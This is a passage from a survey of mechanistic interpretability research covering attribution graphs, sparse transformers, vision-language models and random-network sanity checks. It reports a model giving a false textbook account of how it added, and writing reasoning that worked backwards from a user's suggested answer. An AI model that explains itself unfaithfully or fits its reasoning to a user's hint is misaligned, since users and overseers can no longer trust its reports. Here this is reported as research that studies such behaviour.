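In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. One goes from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", consistent with the model first identifying the state Dallas is in. The other goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", consistent with a memorised connection between the two cities.

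To check the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. This is good evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer, though these experiments do not measure how much the direct route contributes in an ordinary run.

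In the second case, the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", which leads up to the comparison.

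When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these features with ones for "green", the change affected the last word only if they made it at the line break. They then inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases, often writing a new sentence that led up to it. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words.

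### How the model adds, and how it says it adds

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The graph shows two parallel sets of paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" activating a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The two sets together select 95.

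In between are features that work like entries in an addition table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. Before the threshold, a feature's value is a sum of one contribution from each number. Suppose a single feature tried to detect the sum 5 directly from the two numbers. Its values would satisfy

value(1, 4) + value(2, 3) = value(1, 3) + value(2, 4)

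because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is large, so at least one value on the right must also be large enough to activate the feature. It would then respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. Recognising particular combinations first avoids the problem.

The same table entry is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

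Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but nothing like it appears in the graph, even in the version made for the longer prompt that includes the question. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its data, while its own way of adding emerged because it produced correct answers.

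The model's account is an extreme case of a post-hoc explanation. It is fluent and describes a procedure that does give 95, so reading it wouldn't reveal that it differs from the graph. However, a graph leaves out whatever the error nodes contain and whatever determines the attention patterns, so the model could carry a 1 without the graph showing it.

MIB includes a more direct test for a carried 1, in other models. In 17 + 25, the ones add up to 12, so the school method carries a 1. If a researcher replaces the activation that stores the carried 1 with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, a model that uses the school method should answer 32 instead of 42. The best candidate activation produced the predicted answer in 65% of tests in Llama 3.1 8B and only 44% in Gemma 2 2B. These models may partly track whether a 1 needs to be carried, but the school method does not describe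 well how they add.

Written reasoning can be inaccurate in a similar way even when it comes before the answer. In one problem, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match it. When the problem instead used a square root that Claude could calculate, Claude got the right result whatever answer the user suggested.

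### Checks and admitted limits

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs show only a small part of what the model does.

They also describe their intervention checks as coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features at once, often setting them to the opposite of their normal value, and chose the layer where the effect was largest. Some agreement with the graph is automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to the chosen layer. They regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence, since the procedure can't produce those by itself.

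The addition case shows how such checks can fall short. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 made the model answer 98, which ends in 8 as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give an answer ending in 2, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

More systematic tests gave moderate support. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the influence that the graph predicted. They also made the same changes in the corrected copy and in the real model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

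Frozen attention causes the most obvious failures. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

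Other failures come from the transcoder. When a user requested malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Features can also be too specific. No single feature for saying "during" was active on all twelve prompts that the model completed with that word.

Incorrect labels are another source of mistakes. When the researchers checked addition features on all 10,000 problems with two numbers below 100, they found that they had mislabelled several by relying on example texts. For instance, they had labelled the feature for 6 plus 9 as one that detects sums ending in 5. This kind of check is not possible for a feature related to, say, refusing a request, because there is no complete list of cases.

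Anthropic has since released open-source tools for making attribution graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### Labelling graphs automatically

Grouping and labelling the features in one attribution graph can take a researcher one or two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini instead. The model writes a description of each feature from example texts, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

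They tested it in Google's Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other cases it missed the relevant features, and in the third the pruned graph contained none. The labelling model had an advantage because it was also given the question and could infer that "Texas" should appear somewhere. The interventions provide stronger evidence. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure.

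Patel and colleagues also labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another model pick the ten most interesting. Two held up under human review. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. Gemma's next words were "of the Flathead River", so it may have represented the river before writing "Fork".

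Example texts show when a feature is active, but not what it does on the prompt in question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, therefore group neurons by two sets of scores:

input attribution = token embedding · gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to that embedding

output contribution = neuron's activation · gradient of a logit with respect to that activation

Input attributions and output contributions are both computed as gradient times input, using the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. Neurons belong to the same group if they respond to the same tokens and push the same logits in the same direction. For the capitals task in Llama 3.1 8B, one language model described each group and another used the description to predict the group's scores. These predictions were about as accurate as those made with human labels for input attributions (a correlation of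 0.77 compared with 0.78), and more accurate for output contributions (0.81 compared with 0.65). *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead uses a language model to write variations of the original prompt, to see which features respond to which concept.

Famous circuits are a flawed test of automatic tools, because a tool built on a language model could reproduce a published circuit without analysing the model under study. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes GPT-2's indirect-object circuit from memory, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads.

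### Models trained to have small circuits

All these methods look for simple circuits in models that weren't trained to have them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried training for simplicity instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections.

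They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Keeping only a task's circuit preserved performance on that task, while removing only that circuit severely damaged performance.

In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The circuit is made up of the model's own neurons and weights, so it contains no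 transcoder or error nodes.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The successful prediction is stronger evidence for this explanation than a match on the original task, because it concerns inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

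Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models. Some nodes still take part in several unrelated tasks, and the circuits for more complex behaviours are only partly understood. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

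Gao and colleagues applied the idea to an existing ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside it, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

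## How vision-language models process images, and what each method shows

Heat maps show which patches of a picture affected a vision-language model's answer. To find out how the model uses the information from those patches, researchers study its image encoder and the layers of its language model.

### Heat maps for written answers

The simplest heat map for a vision-language model shows how strongly the answer's tokens attend to each patch. But a head can attend strongly to a patch that does nothing for the answer, so newer methods also use gradients. GLIMPSE scores each attention weight by

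score = max(0, attention weight · gradient of the answer token's logit with respect to that weight)

Suppose a head gives the cat's ear a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 2, and the sofa a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −1. The ear scores 0.8, and the sofa scores 0 because its gradient is negative. A plain attention map would rank the sofa first. GLIMPSE then combines the scores from all heads and layers, giving more weight to later layers and to layers with large gradients.

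Shen evaluated several kinds of heat map for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 32B in three ways. He compared them with maps that people had made of the regions relevant to each question, and he ran two tests of faithfulness. In the deletion test, he removed the highest-ranked patches first and recorded how much of the model's confidence in its answer remained. In the insertion test, he restored those patches to a blurred picture and recorded how much confidence returned. Confidence is scaled so that the blurred picture scores 0 and the full picture scores 1. The table gives averages over the first 30% of patches.

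| Heat map | Correlation with human maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The human maps did best on both faithfulness tests, although the people who made them knew nothing about Qwen. A map can therefore score well on these tests by showing where the evidence is in the picture, without containing information about the model. GLIMPSE's lead over the other methods may also be partly due to tuning, because Shen reports the settings that gave the best results. Without the extra weight for later layers, GLIMPSE's correlation with the human maps fell from 0.250 to −0.167.

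Heat maps can provide clues about hallucinations, in which a model describes something that isn't in the picture. When Shen asked what was in some dishes, the model's list included noodles, and the map for that word highlighted an area with nothing like noodles. The model also described a men's restroom as unisex, and the map highlighted the sinks rather than the urinal. Shen concludes that the model gave too little weight to the urinal. But the model's answer mentioned urinals, so it had recognised them, and the map does not explain why it failed to connect them with men.

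In other cases, the model relies too much on the wording of the question. Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024), in *LVLM-Interpret*, showed LLaVA 1.5 a picture of a garbage truck. The model answered that the door was open or closed depending on how they phrased the question. Their relevance scores, which combine attention and gradients, were higher for the question's words than for the picture. When they asked about the colour of a man's shirt, the picture scored higher. The answer changed when they recoloured the shirt but not when they rephrased the question.

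In both examples, editing the input is enough to show what the answer depends on. The scores help find such cases because nobody has to guess which edit to try. They don't show whether the image encoder failed to represent the door's position or the language model ignored it.

### Written labels in CLIP

The apple that CLIP classifies as a phone is an example of a typographic attack, in which misleading text in an image changes the model's answer. Goh and colleagues' multimodal neurons suggest how this can happen. Such a neuron responds both to a thing and to its written name, so its activation doesn't indicate to later layers which of the two is present.

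Researchers have since divided CLIP's image vectors into contributions from individual patches, layers and attention heads, and have trained sparse networks to find features in them, according to an overview by Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. CLIP's transformer encoder adds the outputs of its parts to a residual stream, as a language model does. Leaving aside rescaling, the match between a picture and a text is therefore a sum:

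match with "phone" = Σ (contribution of each part to the image vector · text vector for "phone")

If the match is 0.25 and one attention head contributes 0.10, that head accounts for 40% of it. As with the "cat" logit, this percentage excludes any contribution the head makes by changing the input to later layers.

Ding and colleagues traced such indirect effects with transcoders, the sparse replacements for MLP layers. Their inputs to CLIP were icons for abstract concepts, such as a face with flames for "angry". They started from the concept's score and passed credit backwards through the positive connections, in proportion to each connection's size. For example, if features for fire and for a face contribute 3 and 1 to "angry", they receive 75% and 25% of the credit. Features for colours and simple shapes received most of the credit in every layer, but the share for object features grew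 with depth.

Icons that spelled out the concept activated a different pathway, from features for lines and shapes to features for text. This pathway was much weaker in DINOv2, an image encoder trained on images without captions.

To test the circuits, Ding and colleagues added noise to the features on the routes with the most credit. When those features accounted for half the credit, fairly strong noise cut the probability of the right concept by a factor of about seven. The same noise in a random set of features had a far smaller effect.

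The feature labels are less certain. GPT-5-nano listed the things visible in the icons, and Ding and colleagues labelled each feature with the things whose presence correlated best with its activation. For any one picture, they considered only labels for things present in it. A feature that responds to both red and circles is therefore labelled "red" when the picture contains no circle. This makes a circuit easier to read, but it can hide that the feature has more than one meaning.

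### Connections that carry a class

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections that an image encoder needs to recognise a class, such as corgis. They studied OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and ViT-B, a vision transformer trained to classify images.

Researchers can corrupt a text prompt by swapping one name for another. A picture has no such unit to swap, so Żukowska and colleagues used pictures in which software had replaced the object with plausible background. They went through the connections between heads and MLPs one at a time, replacing each connection's value with its value from the picture without the object. If the class score hardly changed, they dropped the connection from the circuit.

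In ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on pictures of the target class. Circuits found with a gradient-based method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. However, a circuit that always output "corgi" would also score 100% on pictures of corgis. Combining the circuits for two classes allowed the model to distinguish those classes, which is some evidence that the circuits don't simply output the same class for every picture.

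The way Żukowska and colleagues altered the pictures also limits what they can find. Both versions of a picture have the same background, so dropping a connection that carries only background information has no effect. If a model recognised wolves by the snow behind them, this method would leave out the connections that detect the snow, whereas a Grad-CAM map could highlight it. The researchers consider this restriction an advantage because they want circuits for objects, but it makes the circuits unsuitable for finding shortcuts in the background.

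Circuits for related classes were more similar than circuits for unrelated ones. The circuit for revolvers, for instance, had the most in common with those for rifles. But the search did not find the same circuit every time. Żukowska and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. Circuits found for the same class with different samples of pictures had overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers attribute this variation to redundancy in the model. If either of two routes is enough, the search can drop whichever it tests first and keep the other.

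They also found circuits for typographic attacks by comparing pictures with and without a misleading word. For each component in such a circuit, they calculated the average direction in which the word shifted its activation, then removed that direction while the model ran. With large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. With a more intrusive type of overlay, accuracy fell more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Changing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

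Accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, a partial recovery. But changing only the early layers stopped most attacks. Together with the separate route for text that Ding and colleagues found, this suggests that CLIP processes written words and objects partly separately, starting in its early layers.

### Removing an object from LLaVA

Neo and colleagues asked where a vision-language model keeps information about an object after the image encoder has processed the image. The encoder mixes information from all patches, so the token at a cat's location may not hold the information about the cat. Earlier research had also found "register" tokens, which are background tokens with unusually large norms that seem to hold information about the whole image.

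They selected pictures from COCO, a large collection in which people have marked the objects. Each picture had fewer than four marked objects, including a target that appeared only once and covered about 2 to 4% of the area. They kept a picture only if the model recognised the target in the original but not after they covered the target with noise. This excluded cases where the model could guess the object from its surroundings, and left 4,318 pictures.

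They then replaced chosen visual tokens with an average token and asked the model to describe the picture, to say whether the object was there, and, for a separate set of 100 pictures, to answer questions such as what was on the bed. As a baseline, they used Integrated Gradients to rank the visual tokens by how much each contributed to the answer "Yes" when the model was asked whether the object was in the picture. The table shows how often LLaVA 1.5's correct answers became wrong after the replacement.

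| Tokens replaced | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, about 13 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and immediate neighbours, about 33 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours, 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Register tokens, about 3 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Top 20 by Integrated Gradients | 33% | 21% | 18% |
| Top 40 by Integrated Gradients | 49% | 36% | 50% |
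| Top 60 by Integrated Gradients | 59% | 49% | 71% |
| Top 100 by Integrated Gradients | 77% | 51% | 84% |
| Top 250 by Integrated Gradients | 77% | 69% | 98% |
| Random 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |

Removing the object's own tokens and their immediate neighbours had more than twice the effect of removing the object's tokens alone, so the information is local but spreads slightly beyond the object. Integrated Gradients also found relevant tokens, since removing its top 40 had a far larger effect than removing 40 random ones. But removing the 33 tokens at and around the object had as much effect as removing about 100 chosen by Integrated Gradients.

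Neo and colleagues located the object tokens from human annotations of the images, not with a mechanistic method, so the result doesn't compare mechanistic interpretability with attribution. It shows that someone who already knows where the object is can choose tokens better than Integrated Gradients can. A user who needs a heat map usually doesn't know this.

Two of the three tests also put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage, because its scores explained the answer to the yes-or-no question, not the description or the answer to the open question. The fairest comparison is therefore on the yes-or-no question, where Integrated Gradients still did worse (36% compared with 51%). Part of this gap may come from redundancy. If two neighbouring tokens each carry enough information to identify a cup, removing the whole region removes both, while a ranking of single tokens may include only one.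 Scoring regions instead might have worked better, and Neo and colleagues tested no other attribution method.

The results also seem to come from about 40 pictures, not 4,318. All of LLaVA 1.5's percentages for the first two tests, except those for random tokens, are multiples of 1/39. For example, the 72% is 71.79% before rounding, or 28 out of 39. With 39 pictures, the gap between 72% and 49% would be nine pictures. The overall pattern is better supported than this one comparison, because it also appears in the open questions and in a related model, LLaVA-Phi. In LLaVA-Phi, replacing the object and its neighbours changed 86% of the yes-or-no answers, compared with 27% for replacing the top 40 tokens by Integrated Gradients.

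### From visual tokens to the answer

Early attempts to trace how visual information reaches the answer gave results that were hard to interpret. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023) applied activation patching to BLIP, a model in which one part processes the question together with the picture and another generates the answer. They added noise to the picture's vectors, restored one internal state at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability this recovered. On 200 questions about colours, restoring a state had a large effect only in the last layer of the first part and the last three layers of the second.

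Palit and colleagues offer two explanations: BLIP may process the picture and the question separately until the end, or its last layers may override whatever happens earlier. The experiment's design makes the second more likely, because the picture's vectors stayed noisy and later layers could read them again after an early state had been restored.

In LLaVA, the visual tokens are part of the same sequence as the words, so researchers can block particular connections between them. Neo and colleagues blocked the connections from the object's region to the position where the answer appears, and separately blocked those from all the other visual tokens. Blocking the other tokens in the first ten layers lowered performance to 88% of its normal level, while blocking the object's region in those layers had no effect. The model may therefore take in the context early and the object later. Cutting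 off the last row of visual tokens from the rest of the picture also had no effect, although an earlier study had suggested that such models collect visual information in that row.

Neo and colleagues also read the visual tokens with the logit lens. Some of the resulting words were more specific than the object's name, such as "cross" and the beginning of "diamond" on a patterned sweater. The lens worked less well in Qwen2-VL 2B, where on average 6.5% of the tokens they checked decoded to the object's name in the best layer, compared with 24% in LLaVA 1.5.

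In a picture of apples, the lens showed numbers at background positions, possibly a count of the apples. But replacing those tokens did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared afterwards. Neo and colleagues suspect the numbers are a by-product of the language model's processing. A readable word at a visual token may therefore be weak evidence of what is in that patch or what the answer depends on.

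### Naming visual features in Gemma

To label a feature in a language model, researchers usually look at the words that activate it. This is harder for visual tokens. Google's Gemma 3 4B turns a picture into 256 visual tokens, each combining information from many patches and matching no word in the vocabulary.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, made attribution graphs for this model using heat maps. They trained a transcoder for each of Gemma's 34 layers and collected the images that most strongly activated each feature in a graph. They then used attention rollout in the image encoder to show which region each visual token mainly represents. People looked at the highlighted regions, named the features, and grouped them into circuits.

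The mechanistic account therefore depends on a post-hoc method for its labels, so a misleading heat map can lead researchers to mislabel a feature. In Shen's comparison, rollout did worst on the deletion test. That result may not apply to Yang and colleagues' maps, because Shen applied rollout to the language model, while they applied it to the encoder's last layers and used only the heads with the most focused attention. Still, they report that their maps sometimes miss the relevant region.

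Labelling also takes much more computation for images than for text. A paragraph can provide hundreds of useful examples because each word has its own context, whereas the 256 tokens of a simple picture may be no more informative than a single word. Computing one graph took 20 minutes on a graphics processor, while finding examples for its roughly 1,000 features took 20 hours.

In the graph for a picture of Mars, features for planets activated a feature that combined the planet's appearance with its name. They also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture showed neither. When Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the model's output changed to Earth. The graph for a sea otter contained a feature for sea lions, probably because the animals look alike. Features that combined appearance and meaning mostly appeared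 from about layer 20 onward, and earlier features tended to be either visual or textual.

Yang and colleagues also studied a common hallucination. When they showed Gemma a hand with six fingers and asked how many fingers it had, the model answered 5. The logit for 6 was no higher than those for unrelated digits, such as 7 or 1. In the graph, a feature that combined the appearance of a hand with the number five led directly to the answer. They found no feature for six or for groups of six objects, although they had found features for groups of three in other pictures. They conclude that the model inferred five fingers from recognising a hand, without counting.

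This explanation is plausible, and a heat map could hardly have provided it, because a map for the answer "5" would probably highlight the hand whether or not the model had counted the fingers. But the graph doesn't show where the model lost the sixth finger. The encoder may not have represented it clearly, or the language model may have ignored it. The model may also have a feature for six that the transcoders lack. Training a probe on the encoder's output to distinguish five fingers from six would help tell the first two possibilities apart.

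Yang and colleagues checked their circuits mostly by looking at how the output changed, but did not measure how often the expected change occurred. They also ran all their interventions on the replacement model built from their transcoders, so the switch from Mars to Earth may not carry over to the original model. In Anthropic's work on Claude, however, researchers tested their graphs' predictions in the original model.

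### Counting dots

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B to count up to ten objects on a white background, a task that let them control the picture exactly. The model counted correctly in 76% of pictures with black dots and 54% of those with coloured polygons.

The activation patching experiments used pairs of pictures that had different numbers of dots but the same layout. For example, a test might patch activations from a picture with five dots into a run on one with three, to see whether the answer changed from 3 to 5. Before layer 15, replacing all the visual tokens had a strong effect. In layers 15 to 22, the effect shifted to the last token of the prompt, where it peaked at layer 23. Replacing the question tokens had little effect in any layer. The logit lens gave similar results, with the correct number among the top ten tokens between layers 19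 and 26 and in first place by layers 27 and 28.

These experiments show where the model uses information about the number of dots. A probe could not have shown this here. Che and colleagues point out that such pictures are so simple that a linear probe can predict the number with over 99% accuracy before the model has processed them.

Che and colleagues then patched the attention heads one at a time and found that 43 of the 784 heads mattered for counting. To find out what these heads do, they applied a lens to each head's output. One group, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attends to the objects and produces words for numbers, such as the Chinese character for "three". Later heads attend little to the image and seem to collect information about the number from earlier layers. Another late head produced "unnecessary" for a single dot and Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" for larger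 numbers. They interpret this as an estimate of difficulty, although a list of words is weak evidence for such a specific role.

They do not claim to have found a complete circuit, which they consider out of reach in models this large and redundant. But their account may help explain why Xing and colleagues' heat maps sometimes covered the right objects when LLaVA 1.5 gave the wrong number. A model can find the objects in its early layers and still make a mistake when it turns them into a number.

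Che and colleagues used their findings to improve the model. They trained it on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons, encouraged selected layers to attend to the objects, and sharpened the attention of the counting heads. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.36 percentage points on two sets of more realistic pictures and by 1.54 points on three general tests of visual reasoning. Training on the same pictures without the two changes to attention accounted for 4.6 of the 8.36 points, so the mechanistic findings contributed at most about 3.8 points.

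### Instructions for robots

Robot-control models extend vision-language models with a part that generates movements. They may appear to follow instructions when the scene alone reveals the task. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines this in two such models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from recordings of ten tasks. The researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that were not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They then measured how patching each layer of the movement part affected the error in the predicted movement.

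In GR00T, reversing directions had the largest effect, mainly in the early layers. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the model depends little on the noun's meaning when it has an image of the scene. Reversing directions changed the overall pattern of activations comparatively little, so a small change in activations can accompany a large effect on the output.

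The results for π0.5 are less clear. Most of the layer-by-layer findings come from attribution patching. This method is a good guide in GR00T, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the results of exact patching, but not in π0.5, where the two methods disagreed even about the sign of the effect for reversed directions.

Neither kind of patching shows that the models interpret instructions correctly, because the researchers always compared the predicted movement with the one in the original recording. If they changed "left" to "right" and the model correctly predicted a movement to the right, that movement would count as an error, just as a random one would. To tell the two apart, they would have to let the robot carry out the changed instruction.

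## Comparing explanations with those of random networks

To test an explanation method, researchers apply it to a trained network, then replace the network's weights with random numbers and apply it again. The randomized network has learned nothing, so if the method produces an equally good explanation of it, the explanation of the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned. The test can be used on heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits.

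*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis returned brain locations that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% significance threshold, testing 10,000 locations containing only noise would produce about 500 false positives.

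### Heat maps from randomised classifiers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs. They worked from the output down to the input, making a new heat map of the same picture after each step. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomized, although the Grad-CAM maps still scored as close to the originals on one measure of structural similarity. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced almost the same map even when all the weights were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map.

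Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A person could still make out a bird in the maps after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs of the scores changed almost at once. A digit on a black background shows why. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1), where the last two belong to the digit:

| | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
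| Trained network | (0.5, −2, 3, −1) | (0, 0, 3, −1) |
| Random network | (−1, 1, −2, 2) | (0, 0, −2, 2) |

The maps for the trained and random networks both leave the background blank and mark the digit, because multiplying by the input sets the score of every black pixel to zero. If a user colours the maps by the absolute value of the scores, the two maps look much alike.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Integrated Gradients maps for them still showed the shape of the input digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for real explanations. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. The similarity may come from the architecture, since even a single convolutional layer with random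 weights produced maps that traced edges.

### What the test leaves open

The test's result depends on the pictures. In a photograph of one bird against a plain sky, two maps may look alike because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures containing both a shape and a digit, and compared a model trained to recognise the shape with one trained to recognise the digit. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed this version of the test by highlighting the object that determined the label. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed a full randomisation test on simple synthetic images.

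The result from Adebayo and colleagues counts against using Guided Backprop to debug a classifier of photographs, since a user could not tell a trained network from a broken one by looking at the explanations. A method that fails on photographs may still be useful elsewhere, and Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a step towards stricter evaluation rather than a verdict on existing methods.

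Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is right. A program that generated random noise using the network's weights as the seed would pass, because any change to the weights would change the noise. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer designed to produce its own heat maps, and reports that the maps change greatly when the weights do.

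### Probes on random language models

For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Researchers train the same probe on many randomised copies of the model and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained model, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

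In one experiment, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. In every layer, they did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT, although the gap between BERT and the random versions widened in later layers. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the probe itself can learn which words are common in positive reviews.

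When probed for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers give higher accuracy than the random versions. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after random layers process them. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the trained network and on the random one is therefore a better measure of what the layers have learned than accuracy alone.

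A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of named places, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the random ones, and in the final layers the difference was far too large to be chance. The model learns something about geography in its layers, but anyone who compared the probe only with guessing would greatly overestimate how much.

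### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. A language model described each of 100 dictionary items from each SAE, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the item. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and random networks.

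The scores fell almost to chance in a control condition that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, so that "cat" had a different vector each time. In the random networks, "cat" keeps the same vector wherever it appears, and an SAE can find an item for it.

Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself provides the structure, because any given word or topic appears in only a few texts. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are their directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

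Wx = (WD)z

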